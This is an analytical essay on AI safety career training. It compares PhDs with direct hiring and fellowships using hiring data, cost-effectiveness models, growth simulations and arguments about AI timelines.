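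Companies have a larger effect earlier in people's careers. Of new American computing PhDs whose jobs were known, 61.7% went into industry in 2025 and 32.2% stayed in academia. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) notes that hedge funds were already paying some new graduates more than $1 million a year, which universities can't match, before AI companies began to compete with the funds. Among departments with unfilled posts, 46% said the main reason was that candidates turned down their offers, and only 21% blamed a lack of qualified candidates. Some of those who declined will have chosen another university, but others probably chose a company.

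The number of professors is also falling. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found 6.6% fewer assistant professors and 5.4% fewer full professors in departments that report every year. Departments expected to hire about 11.5% more assistant professors the following year. That would help PhD applicants because junior professors often have more time for each student.

### Funding and visas in 2025 and 2026

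American universities have cut their computer science PhD intakes while applications have risen. In 63 departments that the Computing Research Association has followed since 2020, the number of new PhD students fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025. Applications to the same departments rose from about 20,000 in 2022 to over 35,000 in 2025. The number of PhDs awarded reached a record in 2025, but only because the many students who started in the early 2020s were finishing. The association expects fewer graduates in the early 2030s.

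The Association of American Universities blames uncertainty about federal funding for a 15% fall in doctoral admissions at major research universities. Federal grants pay for many PhD students, and a professor who doesn't know whether a grant will continue may not want to promise someone five years of support. The association also reports that early-career researchers are not winning their first grants even when reviewers rate their proposals highly. It represents universities that want this funding restored, but the survey of computing departments confirms that PhD intakes have fallen.

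Visas matter because international students submitted 77% of the computing PhD applications. The United States issued a third fewer visas to international students in 2025. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of 2025 International Student Admissions* found that visa problems were the main reason international graduate students turned down American offers. Even so, doctoral applicants accepted offers at a steady or rising rate. Only 17% of the 433 universities surveyed replied, so this is weak evidence that foreign PhD students are still coming as before.

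For someone who can get a student visa, a PhD in the United States may be easier to arrange than a job there. Employers usually have to enter a lottery for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, while student visas have no annual limit. One commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* called American higher education one of the easiest ways to get long-term permission to work in the country, and far cheaper than most alternatives if someone else pays for the PhD.

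In Britain, many AI students train at doctoral training centres, which receive public money to teach a small group of PhD students each year. A 2024 commenter put their acceptance rate at about 10%. Oxford's centre for autonomous machines had more than 200 applications for about a dozen places, according to the University of Oxford's *Annual Review 2022/23* (2023). Bristol's centre for practice-oriented AI advertises about ten funded four-year places a year on its *Funding* page, and only one or two can go to students from outside the UK. British students have also gained most from recent increases in funding. The University of Oxford's *Study at the EPSRC Centre for Doctoral Training* lists funding of £31,000 a year for students who pay home fees and start in October 2026.

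Some funding is specifically for safety or governance. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, has paid for PhDs on existential safety through its Vitalik Buterin fellowships. The University of Oxford's *Industry studentships* advertises a four-year place run jointly with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, starting in October 2027. A student who brings their own funding can approach an excellent professor who is interested in safety but has no grant for it.

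### Who would have taken the place otherwise?

One argument for the PhD route is that it displaces fewer people who want to work on safety. Suppose Anna can take either a junior job at a safety organisation or a PhD place with a computer vision professor. If she turns down the job, the organisation hires Ben, who also wants to work on safety and is nearly as good. If she turns down the PhD, the professor takes Clara, who plans to work on self-driving cars. So if Anna takes the job, the field gains her while Ben keeps looking, but if she takes the PhD, it gains Ben now and perhaps Anna in five years.

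This works only if the organisation could hire Ben when Anna turns the job down. Many applicants fall short of what employers want, so the job might stay empty. Suppose Ben would do 90% as much useful work as Anna, and Anna has a 50% chance of moving into safety after her PhD. For each year after the PhD would end, taking the PhD adds half a year of Anna's work on average. Taking the job adds a tenth of a year if the organisation would otherwise have hired Ben, but a full year if it would have hired nobody. The job is the better choice if the chance of hiring nobody is above about 44%, even without counting the work Anna would do in the job during the five years of the PhD.

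The argument also depends on the professor. A place with a famous safety researcher at Berkeley will probably go to someone who cares about safety whether Anna applies or not, just as a safety job would. She adds most by taking a place with a professor whose other applicants have no interest in safety, but she is also most likely to lose interest in safety there. If Ben can easily find another safety job, the field loses very little when Anna takes this one.

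### How much is a year of research worth?

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published models quantifying some of these trade-offs. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at their most productive. The scientist must stay in AI and work on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people fooling models with altered inputs.

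Other work counts for more or less than this. The model multiplies a person's hours by six factors and adds up the results over a career of up to 60 years:

QARYs = role × ability × total over time of (hours worked × relevance of topic × productivity × time discount × chance of still being in AI)

The role factor is 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student. To judge whether its training programmes were good value, the center compared them with two hypothetical grants, one paying a scientist for a year and the other paying a PhD student for five years. Both people work on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only in response to a particular input. Without the grant, both would have worked on something irrelevant to safety.

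| | Research scientist | PhD student |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $500,000 for one year | $250,000 for five years |
| Role | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ability, compared with the average | 10 | 10 |
| Relevance of topic | 10 | 10 |
| QARYs | 84 | 8.7 |
| QARYs per $1 million | 170 | 35 |

The scientist's ability and relevance multiply to 100. The model discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, so work spread over the coming year is worth, on average, about 0.9 times as much as work done immediately. Slightly imperfect productivity then lowers the total to 84.

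A reply below the post roughly calculates the student's value as 100 × 0.1 (role) × 0.5 (productivity halfway through a PhD) × 5 (years) × 0.5 (delay) = 12.5. According to the reply, correcting the rough numbers lowers this to about 8.4. But with a 20% discount, work spread over five years has an average value of 0.6, so the same calculation should give 15. The full model must therefore include larger deductions for inexperience or for students who leave AI.

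Funding the scientist looks almost five times as cost-effective as funding the PhD student, but this depends mostly on the role factor, which counts a student's work as a tenth of a scientist's. If the student's work counted for about half as much as the scientist's, the two grants would be equally cost-effective. Half would be generous for a first-year student, but perhaps not for someone like Andy Zou or Collin Burns, who led influential safety research during their PhDs.

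### Where does the tenfold ability come from?

Readers doubted these figures. One asked how funding one scientist for a year could be worth more than 80 years of research. Oliver Z, who worked at the center, confirmed that the figure assumed a topic ten times as relevant as usual and a researcher ten times better than the average scientist. Another reader found ability set to 1 in every file of the center's code they checked and asked where the 10 came from, but nobody answered in that discussion.

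The assumption makes both grants look ten times better than they would with an average researcher. It doesn't affect the comparison between them, because it applies equally to the scientist and the student, but it is harder to justify for the student. According to the post, researchers' ability may vary enormously in hindsight, but nobody can be nearly as confident in advance. A funder can read a scientist's papers, but has much less evidence for judging someone who is about to start a PhD.

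Oliver Z also defended valuing an average scientist at ten times an average new PhD. He argued that scientist jobs are very selective and that scientists probably have more than ten times as many citations. Citations are poor evidence for this, since scientists have usually had many more years to collect them.

The post describes most of its inputs as first guesses, often made after "a short moment of thought". It also shows that the results could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of which topics matter. The models are therefore more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for choosing a grant.

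### The years the comparison leaves out

The comparison with the scientist covers only the grant period, so it leaves out the main reason for doing a PhD. Elsewhere, the post gives new PhDs an average role factor of about 0.67, since many become scientists and a few become professors. If our student kept working on trojans at the same level of ability, the first year after the PhD would be worth about 20 QARYs, even after discounting for the five-year wait. Lower productivity and the chance of leaving AI would reduce this, but that year could still be worth more than the whole PhD.

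Counting later work makes a large difference to the center's other results. The center estimated that research stipends for undergraduates would produce 340 QARYs per $1 million, twice as many as paying the scientist. Undergraduates are years away from their best work, but the model counts their whole careers and only one year of the scientist's.

The value of those later years depends on the discount rate. The center chose 20% because research topics often grow exponentially at first, so people who start early can influence many who follow. It thought 30% was also plausible, and that expecting powerful AI soon would be a reason to go higher. A year of research that starts five years from now is worth about a third as much as one that starts today if the rate is 20%, and about a sixth as much if it is 30%. The post also includes the opposite view, that the most useful safety research will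 need more advanced models than exist today. In that case, later research could be worth more.

Neither grant represents direct hiring. The scientist is already trained and exceptionally good, while a beginner in a safety job is much closer to the model's engineer or PhD student. The models support paying excellent researchers to switch to safety, but they don't show that a job is better training than a PhD.

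### What does each route cost today?

The table shows what beginners receive on each route. It leaves out office space, staff, tuition and the supervisor's time.

| Route | Rate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship, ten weeks | $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing | About $30,000 |
| Anthropic fellowship, four months | $3,850 a week | About $67,000 |
| American PhD, five years | About $40,000 a year | About $200,000 |
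| Oxford PhD for a home student, four years | £31,000 a year | £124,000 |

The American figure comes from Fortune, which reports that some students live on such stipends for up to seven years. Salaries for junior safety researchers vary widely between non-profits and AI companies. Anthropic's fellowship pays $3,850 a week, which would come to about $200,000 over a full year and gives a rough idea of the upper end. At that rate, one year of a junior researcher's pay would cover an American PhD student's stipend for five years. A beginner who chose a PhD over a job at that salary would give up about $160,000 a year before tax.

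Safety funders usually pay nothing towards a PhD, because governments, universities and professors' grants cover most students. A safety organisation that later hires a graduate therefore gets years of training without paying for it. This saving matters less to employers whose main shortage is supervisors rather than money.

The center's figures also give an estimate of how much research is lost to supervision. A senior researcher who spends five hours a week on a beginner gives up an eighth of a 40-hour week. For the scientist in the model, that is a loss of 10.5 QARYs a year. A beginner as able as the model's PhD student, with the same role factor of 0.1 and half of peak productivity, would produce only about 4.5 in their first year. The organisation would lose research by hiring them, and would recover it only if they stayed and improved. With a role factor of 0.25, which a good engineer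 might well deserve, the beginner would produce more than the supervisor loses. But a translation professor who spends the same five hours on a student takes no time away from safety research.

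## How long before PhD-trained researchers arrive, and what does the wait do to the field's growth?

A beginner who applies for American PhDs in December 2026 will usually start in September 2027 and, at the typical pace, finish in about May 2033. If they then need six months to a year to learn safety work, they will be a capable safety researcher in late 2033 or the first half of 2034. The lag between choosing this training route and working as a capable safety researcher is therefore about seven years. For someone who goes straight into a safety job, the lag is probably two to four years, though nobody seems to have measured it.

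### Where the years go

University admissions calendars lengthen the wait before a PhD starts. Most American programmes accept applications only once a year, with deadlines in early or mid-December for a start the next September. As *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out, missing a round means waiting another year. Someone who first considers a PhD in January 2027 can't start one of these programmes until September 2028, 20 months later. One commenter on that piece applied in two weeks and received an offer, but warned that reference letters are the slowest and most awkward thing to arrange at short notice. Some British programmes have spring deadlines for students who bring their own funding.

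The degree accounts for most of the wait. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics surveys everyone who receives a research doctorate. According to its *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, people who finished a computer science PhD in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from starting the programme. The median was 6.8 years from starting graduate school and 8 years from finishing a bachelor's degree, and the median age at completion was 30. The longer figures include separate master's degrees and time spent in jobs. A beginner whom universities will admit straight away can expect to take about 5.7 years, and one who needs a master's first can expect to take longer.

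British PhDs are usually shorter, but good figures are hard to find. HEPI's *Universities continue to fail the non-traditional part-time mature PhD student* criticises the lack of public data on completion rates. At SWBio, a biosciences training partnership, 86% of students who started between 2012 and 2014 submitted a thesis within four years, according to its *PhD submission rates*. That figure excludes anyone who withdrew in the first year, and biology may not be a good guide to AI.

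The American median also covers only people who graduated. According to Times Higher Education's *PhD completion rates, 2013* (2013), England's funding council expected 72.9% of British and EU students who began full-time doctorates in 2010–11 to qualify within seven years. The projection is old and covers every subject, but it suggests that plans for the field's growth should allow for perhaps a quarter of PhD students to take more than seven years or never finish.

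A graduate who studied another AI topic then has to learn about safety. Richard Ngo's view that the background takes months seems reasonable for the reading, but judgement may take longer. Evan Hubinger told Chris Leong, in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, that training was the hardest part of growing the field, because people need a working picture of both AI and AI safety. Hubinger thought the easiest way to get one was to copy it from someone who has it, since a learner can question a person but not a text. A student who has spent a summer on a safety team will need much less time for this after graduating.

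Fellows wait less than PhD students before they start. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026), a directory of ways into the field, reports that fellowships typically recruit once or twice a year, with short application windows. Many of the coming winter's programmes had closed to applicants by October 2026. MATS has three rounds a year, so missing one delays an applicant by about four months, instead of the twelve months under a yearly intake.

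The table adds up these stages. The times for job hunting and for close supervision at work are rough assumptions, based on employers' view that beginners need a year or more of help.

| Stage | American PhD | British PhD | Fellowship, then a job | Direct hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying and waiting | 9 months | 9 months | 3–6 months | 3–6 months |
| Degree or fellowship | 5.7 years | 4 years | 3–15 months | None |
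| Learning safety work on the job | 6–12 months | 6–12 months | 1–2 years | 2–3 years |
| Total lag | About 7 years | 5–6 years | 1.5–4 years | 2–3.5 years |

The people at the end of each column won't have the same skills. A direct hire may have had much less practice at choosing projects than a PhD graduate, so if an organisation needs a research lead, a direct hire may take longer to be ready than the table suggests.

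The seven-year wait for PhD-trained researchers applies to people who haven't started a PhD. The field can also recruit from the new PhDs that universities already produce. NCSES counted 1,772 in computer science in the United States in 2024, and persuading 40 of them to move into safety would have added 40 trained researchers within months.

### How large is the field, and how fast is it growing?

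In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked in technical AI safety, and another 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical jobs. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. For the newer technical figure, McAleese guessed the size of each of 67 active organisations, including university groups, from staff pages, LinkedIn and publications. A curve fitted to the totals gave annual growth of 21% in technical staff and 24% in the number of organisations.

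Going from 300 to 600 in three years would mean growth of 26% a year. Some of that increase comes from better counting, since the newer list includes organisations that the older one missed. But 21% may be too low, because the analysis uses each organisation's present size for every year since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, its first year. Overstating the field's early size makes its later growth look too slow.

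The total is probably too low as well. One reader of the analysis thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese's revisions had consistently raised the figures for past years, and calculated that the latest count might need to rise by 50% to 100%. That would put the technical field at roughly 900 to 1,200 people in 2025. But the list also includes 20 people at MATS, many of whom support researchers instead of doing research.

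Counts of safety staff at AI companies depend heavily on how safety work is defined. In 2026, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for a Bloomberg column, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, including 119 at Anthropic. McAleese had counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Glass.ai used a much broader definition, which included security, users' mental health and fellows on temporary contracts. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said Glass.ai's figures were too low, though none gave a corrected figure.

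There seems to be no full count of the field for 2026. If technical staff grew by another 21%, the field gained about 127 people, almost exactly as many as MATS offered places to in its summer programme. The true number of openings is larger, because people leave jobs and the 2025 count probably missed many people. But the summer programme was only one of several fellowship intakes that year, so fellowships could easily train people faster than employers create jobs.

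McAleese also compared the field with the Human Genome Project, which employed about 3,000 researchers according to an estimate from ChatGPT. At 21% a year, technical AI safety would take a little over eight years to grow from 600 people to 3,000. It would reach that size in late 2033 or 2034, about when someone applying for an American PhD in December 2026 would be ready to contribute.

### A simple model of growth

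The following model is only an illustration, but it shows when a new group of PhD graduates would make a noticeable difference. Suppose each senior researcher trains k beginners for T years, and a share p of those beginners become senior. If nobody leaves, the number of seniors after each round of training is

new number of seniors = old number × (1 + kp)

If 100 seniors each train two beginners (k = 2) for three years (T = 3), and half of those beginners become senior (p = 0.5), the field gains 100 seniors and has 200 after three years. If those 200 do the same, it has 400 after six years.

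Now suppose that 100 other people start PhDs each year, and that 40 of each year's group join safety organisations as senior researchers six years later. This would happen if about 73 graduated, as in the English projection, and a little over half of the graduates moved into safety. Nobody knows whether that many would move. The first 40 arrive when the field already has 400 senior researchers, so they add 10%.

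The graduates matter more if the field grows slowly. If kp is 0.5 instead of 1, perhaps because each senior can train only one beginner, the field grows from 100 seniors to 150 after three years and 225 after six. The same 40 graduates then add about 18% to the year-six total. The table continues both versions to year nine, when the first graduates have finished training beginners of their own and three more groups have arrived.

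| Year | kp = 1, direct hiring only | kp = 1, with PhD graduates | kp = 0.5, direct hiring only | kp = 0.5, with PhD graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| 6 | 400 | 440 | 225 | 265 |
| 9 | 800 | 1,000 | 338 | 518 |

By year nine, the PhD route has added 25% to the faster-growing field and 53% to the slower one. A funder who looked only at year six would greatly underestimate its effect, because the first graduates would have only just arrived. In the first five years, the only benefit is any safety research the students do during their PhDs.

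These two growth rates, about 26% and 14% a year, are at least plausible. McAleese's 21% lies between them, although McAleese counted everyone in the field and the model counts only seniors. The value k = 2 also has some support. In 2021, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told Leong that he expected to hire two research engineers and one infrastructure engineer for every researcher. But no study has measured p, and the model treats PhD graduates as senior on arrival, which favors the PhD route.

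### When does the PhD route slow growth?

The model so far assumes that safety organisations would have turned the PhD students away, because every senior already has as many beginners as they can train. Losing these applicants to PhDs therefore doesn't reduce direct hiring, and all 40 graduates are additional researchers for the field.

But as the example of Anna and Ben showed, the field loses more from a PhD when it leaves a safety job empty, and in the growth model the field also loses future mentors. Suppose that in the version with kp = 1, all 100 people in the first PhD group had job offers, and employers found nobody else good enough to fill their places. The seniors then train 100 beginners instead of 200, and only 50 become senior. The field has 150 seniors after three years and 300 after six. The 40 PhD graduates bring the total to 340, which is 60 fewer than if nobody had done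 a PhD and 100 fewer than if the PhD students had not had job offers.

Each empty training place leaves the field with half a senior researcher fewer by year three, and one fewer by year six, because the missing senior would have trained others. The PhD adds only 0.4 of a senior researcher on average. So in this version, a PhD reduces the number of seniors in year six if the chance that the job stays empty is above 40%, even before counting the research the person would have done in the job.

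People with a job offer from a team that has time to train them should therefore be much more reluctant to choose a PhD than people whom every safety organisation has rejected. Advice that ignores this difference will be wrong for many readers. Career advisers could ask applicants how close they came to an offer and whether the employer had a good second choice.

### What can go wrong if the field grows too fast?

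Seniors could each take on more beginners, but growth depends on kp, and p may fall when k rises. If each of the 100 seniors trains four people instead of two and only a fifth become senior, kp falls from 1 to 0.8. After three years, there are 180 seniors instead of 200. There are also 320 people who had poor training and didn't become senior, compared with 100 non-seniors if each senior had trained two. Some of the 320 will be useful contributors, but others will have lost three years and may discourage their friends from trying.

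Rapid growth also fills the field with newcomers. In year three of the model with kp = 1, 200 seniors take on 400 beginners, so two-thirds of the 600 people have just arrived. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord warned that a movement that grows quickly may change its core values, become harder to find good work in, or become more likely to collapse. In safety research, values could change simply because new staff choose projects that improve a product when nobody has time to explain why a less popular question matters more.

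Some of Leong's interviewees had similar worries about standards. JJ Hepburn suggested that if funders supported weaker researchers, they should keep them somewhat separate, perhaps in another office, so that they didn't drag down everyone else. That would also separate beginners from the people best able to teach them. Another interviewee replied that the weakest 5% of alignment researchers in 2021 amounted to only about ten people, and that the field's real problem was having too few people. The interviewee would fund anyone who could understand the ideas and was willing to try hard, and would raise the standard if the field reached 10,000 people.

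One commenter on the interviews argued that if Alice asks Bob how to help and Bob gives her a project, the field gets more work on Bob's ideas but loses whatever Alice might have thought of. Telling her to think for herself doesn't help much, since most people's first ideas are fairly predictable. Supervisors with many beginners have a strong reason to hand out projects, because it takes less time than helping each person develop a good idea. A PhD with an AI professor outside safety could bring in different ideas, although the professor may hand out projects too.

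Recruitment may also excite people about building powerful AI. One interviewee, who used the name Janus and worked with the open AI research group EleutherAI, feared that telling more AI researchers about the dangers would have this effect. Janus nevertheless thought that, at that stage, each new person in safety research added more than the last, because there were so many unexplored directions and people's work inspired others. If that was right, growing slowly would also hold back safety research.

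### What does slow growth cost?

The most obvious effect of the wait is that some research never gets done. A beginner who spends three years waiting for a suitable place might have built tests or found flaws in current models, which may be out of date by the time the beginner is ready.

A shortage of future mentors does more harm, because it compounds. One more senior researcher today leads to four after six years if kp is 1, or 2.25 if kp is 0.5. Ord made the same point about movements in general, and thought an hour spent early on building one could well produce a hundred hours of work later. But he expected this growth to slow once a movement had reached the people most naturally interested in it. In AI safety, growth could slow earlier if employers run out of money or posts.

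Extra people can't always make up for lost time. Ord compared some research to building a skyscraper, where workers have to finish each floor before starting the next. For example, researchers who want to prevent models from hiding their intentions may first need a reliable way to detect deception. They would then need time to test possible fixes and to see whether those fixes work on stronger models. Tripling the number of researchers in the final year wouldn't compress all those steps into one year. Ord was less sure of this argument than of the others, and noted that business examples involved delays of a couple of years at most.

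Ord also gave a reason to spend early years on training. People are "nearsighted" about distant problems, so research done long before a danger appears may address the wrong danger or pursue the wrong solution, while a trained researcher can switch to whatever turns out to matter. This favours both routes over rushing every beginner into today's projects. The case for a long PhD is strongest if the critical period is far away. When Ord wrote, surveyed experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040 or 2050. Many people now expect it much sooner, which weakens the case for waiting.

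Commenters on the essay replied that research itself helps a movement grow, because publishing interesting results attracts people who want to do research. A field that only talks about future research attracts people who like talking. Safety organisations that neglect their own projects to train as many people as possible could therefore attract fewer good applicants.

### Why engineers have gone from shortage to glut

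When training takes years and students choose careers based on the current job market, wages and employment can cycle around the point where supply and demand balance. The economist Richard Freeman described this cycle in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). The model is named for the pattern the cycle traces on a graph of wages and employment.

The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* explains the cycle using the creation of NASA in 1958. Employers suddenly wanted more engineers, but new ones took about four years to train, so employers competed for existing engineers. Wages rose, and people complained of a shortage. The high wages led more students to choose engineering. When they graduated, there were more engineers than employers wanted at those wages, so wages fell and people began to talk of a glut. Fewer students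 then chose engineering, which led to another shortage about four years later.

The swings shrink if the number of students responds less strongly to wages than the number of jobs does, or if students look ahead. A student who notices that many others are enrolling can predict a crowded job market and choose something else. Peter Syverson tested Freeman's approach in an economics thesis at Virginia Tech, repeating the analysis for 1948 to 1972 and then extending it to 1986. Syverson found that the model tracked engineering enrolments accurately, and that research spending and engineers' starting salaries relative to other graduates' were important influences.

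AI safety could have a longer cycle, because a PhD student who responds to a shortage in 2026 won't be ready until about 2033. Suppose safety organisations can't fill 200 posts this year, and 400 students start PhDs hoping to get one. By the time they finish, fellowships may have filled the posts, or employers may want different skills.

Universities partly prevent this by limiting places. American departments cut their PhD intakes in 2025, even though the Computing Research Association reports that international applications had risen by 88% since 2022 and domestic ones by 44%. A surge of interest therefore won't produce an equal surge of graduates, and these limits could even prolong a shortage of researchers.

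Employers can also bring in people who need little training. The National Academies report that after the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, employers could adjust the supply of engineers within about a year, which made cycles shorter and wage changes smaller. Fellowships for people with relevant experience could do the same for AI safety. So could staying in touch with a large group of AI researchers who trained on other topics and are willing to move. These researchers can take other AI jobs when there are no openings in safety.

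### What happened after the NIH budget doubled?

American biomedical research shows what can happen when a field trains more people as its funding grows, and the funding then stops growing. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, between 1998 and 2003. Supporters expected the money to make use of an "untapped reservoir of talent" and help more young scientists start laboratories.

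But ten years after the doubling ended, the success rate of grant applications had fallen to a historic low, and the share of laboratories led by young scientists was nearly half what it had been in 1998, according to Pacific Standard's *How We’re Unintentionally Defunding the National Institutes of Health* (2013). The article attributes both declines to the government's failure to sustain the budget after doubling it.

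More money can eventually leave young researchers worse off. Suppose a funder can pay for 100 laboratories and receives 300 applications, so a third succeed. It doubles its budget, and the 200 laboratories hire and train many more people. A few years later, those people and the older researchers submit 800 applications. If the budget still covers only 200 laboratories, the success rate has fallen to a quarter, and established scientists will probably win most of the grants because they have longer records. The funder now pays for twice as much research, but someone who started training during the boom has a worse chance of winning a grant than someone who finished before it.

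AI safety organisations face the same risk, since much of their money comes from a few philanthropists and AI companies whose plans could change. PhD students who start during a boom are especially exposed, because they won't look for jobs until years later. An employer that hires directly can respond to a funding cut by hiring fewer beginners the following year, though this doesn't help the people it has already hired.

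A glut of safety researchers would cause less unemployment than in biomedicine, because AI companies compete for people with AI PhDs, while a biologist trained to run an academic laboratory may have had few similar jobs to turn to. But many of the safety researchers would end up making AI more capable, and the safety organisations that had counted on them would gain little from the wait.

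## Is a five-year training period worth it when the arrival of powerful AI is uncertain?

A beginner who starts an American PhD in September 2027 will probably finish in 2033. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, the student will have spent the last useful years in training, but if it arrives in 2045, they will have had more than a decade after graduating to use what they learned. The choice depends on how likely each date is, how much safety research the student does during the PhD, and how much the training improves their later work.

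### When is an hour of work most valuable?

Toby Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project compared the value of working on existential risks early and late. The main reason he gave for waiting was that people see distant problems less clearly. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early had less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later, partly because other people might have done it anyway or later tools might have made it much easier.

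Ord also gave four reasons to start early: course setting, self-improvement, growth, and serial depth. Course setting means improving the direction of a whole effort, for example by discovering, before hundreds of people have spent years on a popular method, that it can't work on more capable models. Self-improvement means gaining lasting abilities, which people can use for more years if they gain them early. Growth matters because early recruits can recruit and train others, and serial depth matters because some research has to go through its stages in order.

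A PhD is mainly self-improvement, and Ord's example of self-improvement was a university degree. But the advice to get a degree early in a career assumes that the person will have time to use it, and Ord had a period of 25 to 35 years in mind. The typical American PhD takes 5.7 years, which is about a fifth of 30 years but more than half of ten.

He expected the best career advice to change as the danger approached, from movement building and course setting, to gathering flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work. Research skill is one such resource. If powerful AI is only a decade away, these stages overlap, and beginners have to train while specialist work is already urgent.

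### Lawsen's calculation

Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, quantified the trade-off in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). Lawsen used a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. The median was July 2027, but the probability was spread over decades, with only a 7% chance of AGI arriving in 2027 itself and an 11% chance of it not arriving before 2050.

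They also gave a 9% chance that AGI, as the question defined it, already existed, and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, six years away. Lawsen set aside the 9%, which left 91%, and assumed that all work after AGI would be worthless. Someone who delayed their career by six years would then keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value. To make up for the loss, training would have to multiply their later impact by about 2.2.

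These figures describe opinion in early 2023, so they are too old to guide a decision about a PhD in 2026. The method still works with newer forecasts, but it is rough. The fraction 41/91 is the chance of starting work before AGI arrives, which isn't quite the share of pre-AGI working years left after a delay. If AGI came in 2030, someone who delayed starting from 2023 until 2029 would get one year of work instead of seven. If it came in 2060, they would get 31 years instead of 37. In both cases they start before AGI arrives, so Lawsen's fraction doesn't include the lost years.

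Lawsen didn't want readers to take the 45% literally either. Since nobody can forecast AGI reliably, people should spread their probability over a wider range of dates than the Metaculus forecast does. This gives more weight to late dates, when a PhD is worthwhile, but also to very early ones, when it isn't.

The calculation also treats a PhD as six years without work, which Lawsen thought badly wrong. A PhD is more like an entry-level research job, although students in the United States may spend much of the first year or two in classes. Collin Burns was in the second year of his PhD when he led the work on finding what a model represents as true. Some careers require the degree, so a person who skips it often starts a different career sooner, and may also spend the first years of that career learning the basics.

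For these reasons, Lawsen thought that how well a particular PhD suited a person mattered much more than timelines, with some exceptions. For example, if AGI comes very soon, it will probably come from larger versions of today's best models, which academics find hard to study. Lawsen also thought it looked like a mistake to start a PhD without first checking whether the career required one.

### Is early work worth more in a growing field?

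Benjamin Todd replied that Lawsen had valued every year of work before AGI equally. Todd guessed in 2023 that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year, and would still be growing by at least 10–20% a year when the danger arrived. A year of community building would then be worth 10–20% more if it were done one year earlier. He concluded that a year of work now could be worth three to ten times as much as a year of work ten years from now. Growth of 10–20% a year compounds to a factor of 2.6–6.2 over ten years, so a factor of ten would require growth of about 26% a year.

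Todd similarly argued that a hundred researchers would achieve far less in one year than ten would in ten years, because some results have to come before others.

Lawsen answered that the working years a person gives up for a PhD are their most junior ones. Someone who does a five-year PhD, instead of taking a job now and improving steadily for ten years, loses the work they would have produced as a beginner but starts work with at least some of the skill they would have gained in the job. Lawsen added that research done just before AGI can draw on a much clearer picture of what AGI will look like. A growing field may also need research leads more if most newcomers are juniors who need direction. Todd accepted that some work becomes more valuable as AGI approaches.

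Ord's readers had argued over the same issue. One said that in a growing field, people who start early do a larger share of the total work. Another replied that early researchers solve the easy problems and leave harder ones for everyone else, so the two effects cancel out. That reply may be right for a fixed list of separate problems, but it is much less convincing when an early result lets other people begin the next stage.

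### "In ten years" or "within ten years"?

Gleave thought gaining a research lead's skills typically took about five years, so training looked unattractive to someone who expected transformative AI within five years. It looked much better on a ten-year timeframe, which would leave about five years to use the skills. A commenter objected that expecting AI within ten years is very different from expecting it in about ten years, because it might then arrive in nine years or in one. The commenter therefore thought people should usually start research as soon as possible.

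How much a five-year wait matters depends on how likely the person thinks each arrival date is. The table shows how many years of work someone can expect before AI arrives if they start now or wait five years. It doesn't account for retirement or any research done while waiting.

| Belief about arrival | Starting now | Starting in five years | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly ten years from now | 10 years | 5 years | 50% |
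| Certainly within ten years, every date equally likely | 5 years | 1.25 years | 25% |
| Same chance every year, 50% chance within ten years | 14.4 years | 10.2 years | 71% |

The commenter was right about people who are certain that powerful AI will arrive within ten years, because five years of training would take up three-quarters of their working time. But someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of this loses less by training first than someone who expects powerful AI in exactly ten years, because it may still be decades away.

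Another reader replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible world. If a PhD made someone's research three times as good, half the time might be enough. The reader thought this was plausible because a few pieces of research have far more impact than the rest, but gave no measurements. A threefold improvement would justify the wait under two of the beliefs in the table, but someone certain that AI will come within ten years would need a fourfold improvement.

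### How much better must training make someone?

A formula can include the research that students do and the growth of the field. Suppose a person hired directly produces one unit of useful research a year. Transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year, at rate h, and safety research is worthless afterwards. The value of a year's research falls at rate g as the field grows. A PhD lasts T years, and the student produces f units in each of them. Then let

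s = exp(−(h + g)T)

Here s is the share of the direct hire's total value that would come after the first T years, and 1 − s is the share that would come before. The student produces f(1 − s) during the PhD. If training multiplies the person's yearly output by M, they produce Ms afterwards. The two routes are equally good when f(1 − s) + Ms = 1, which gives

break-even multiplier M = (1 − f(1 − s)) / s

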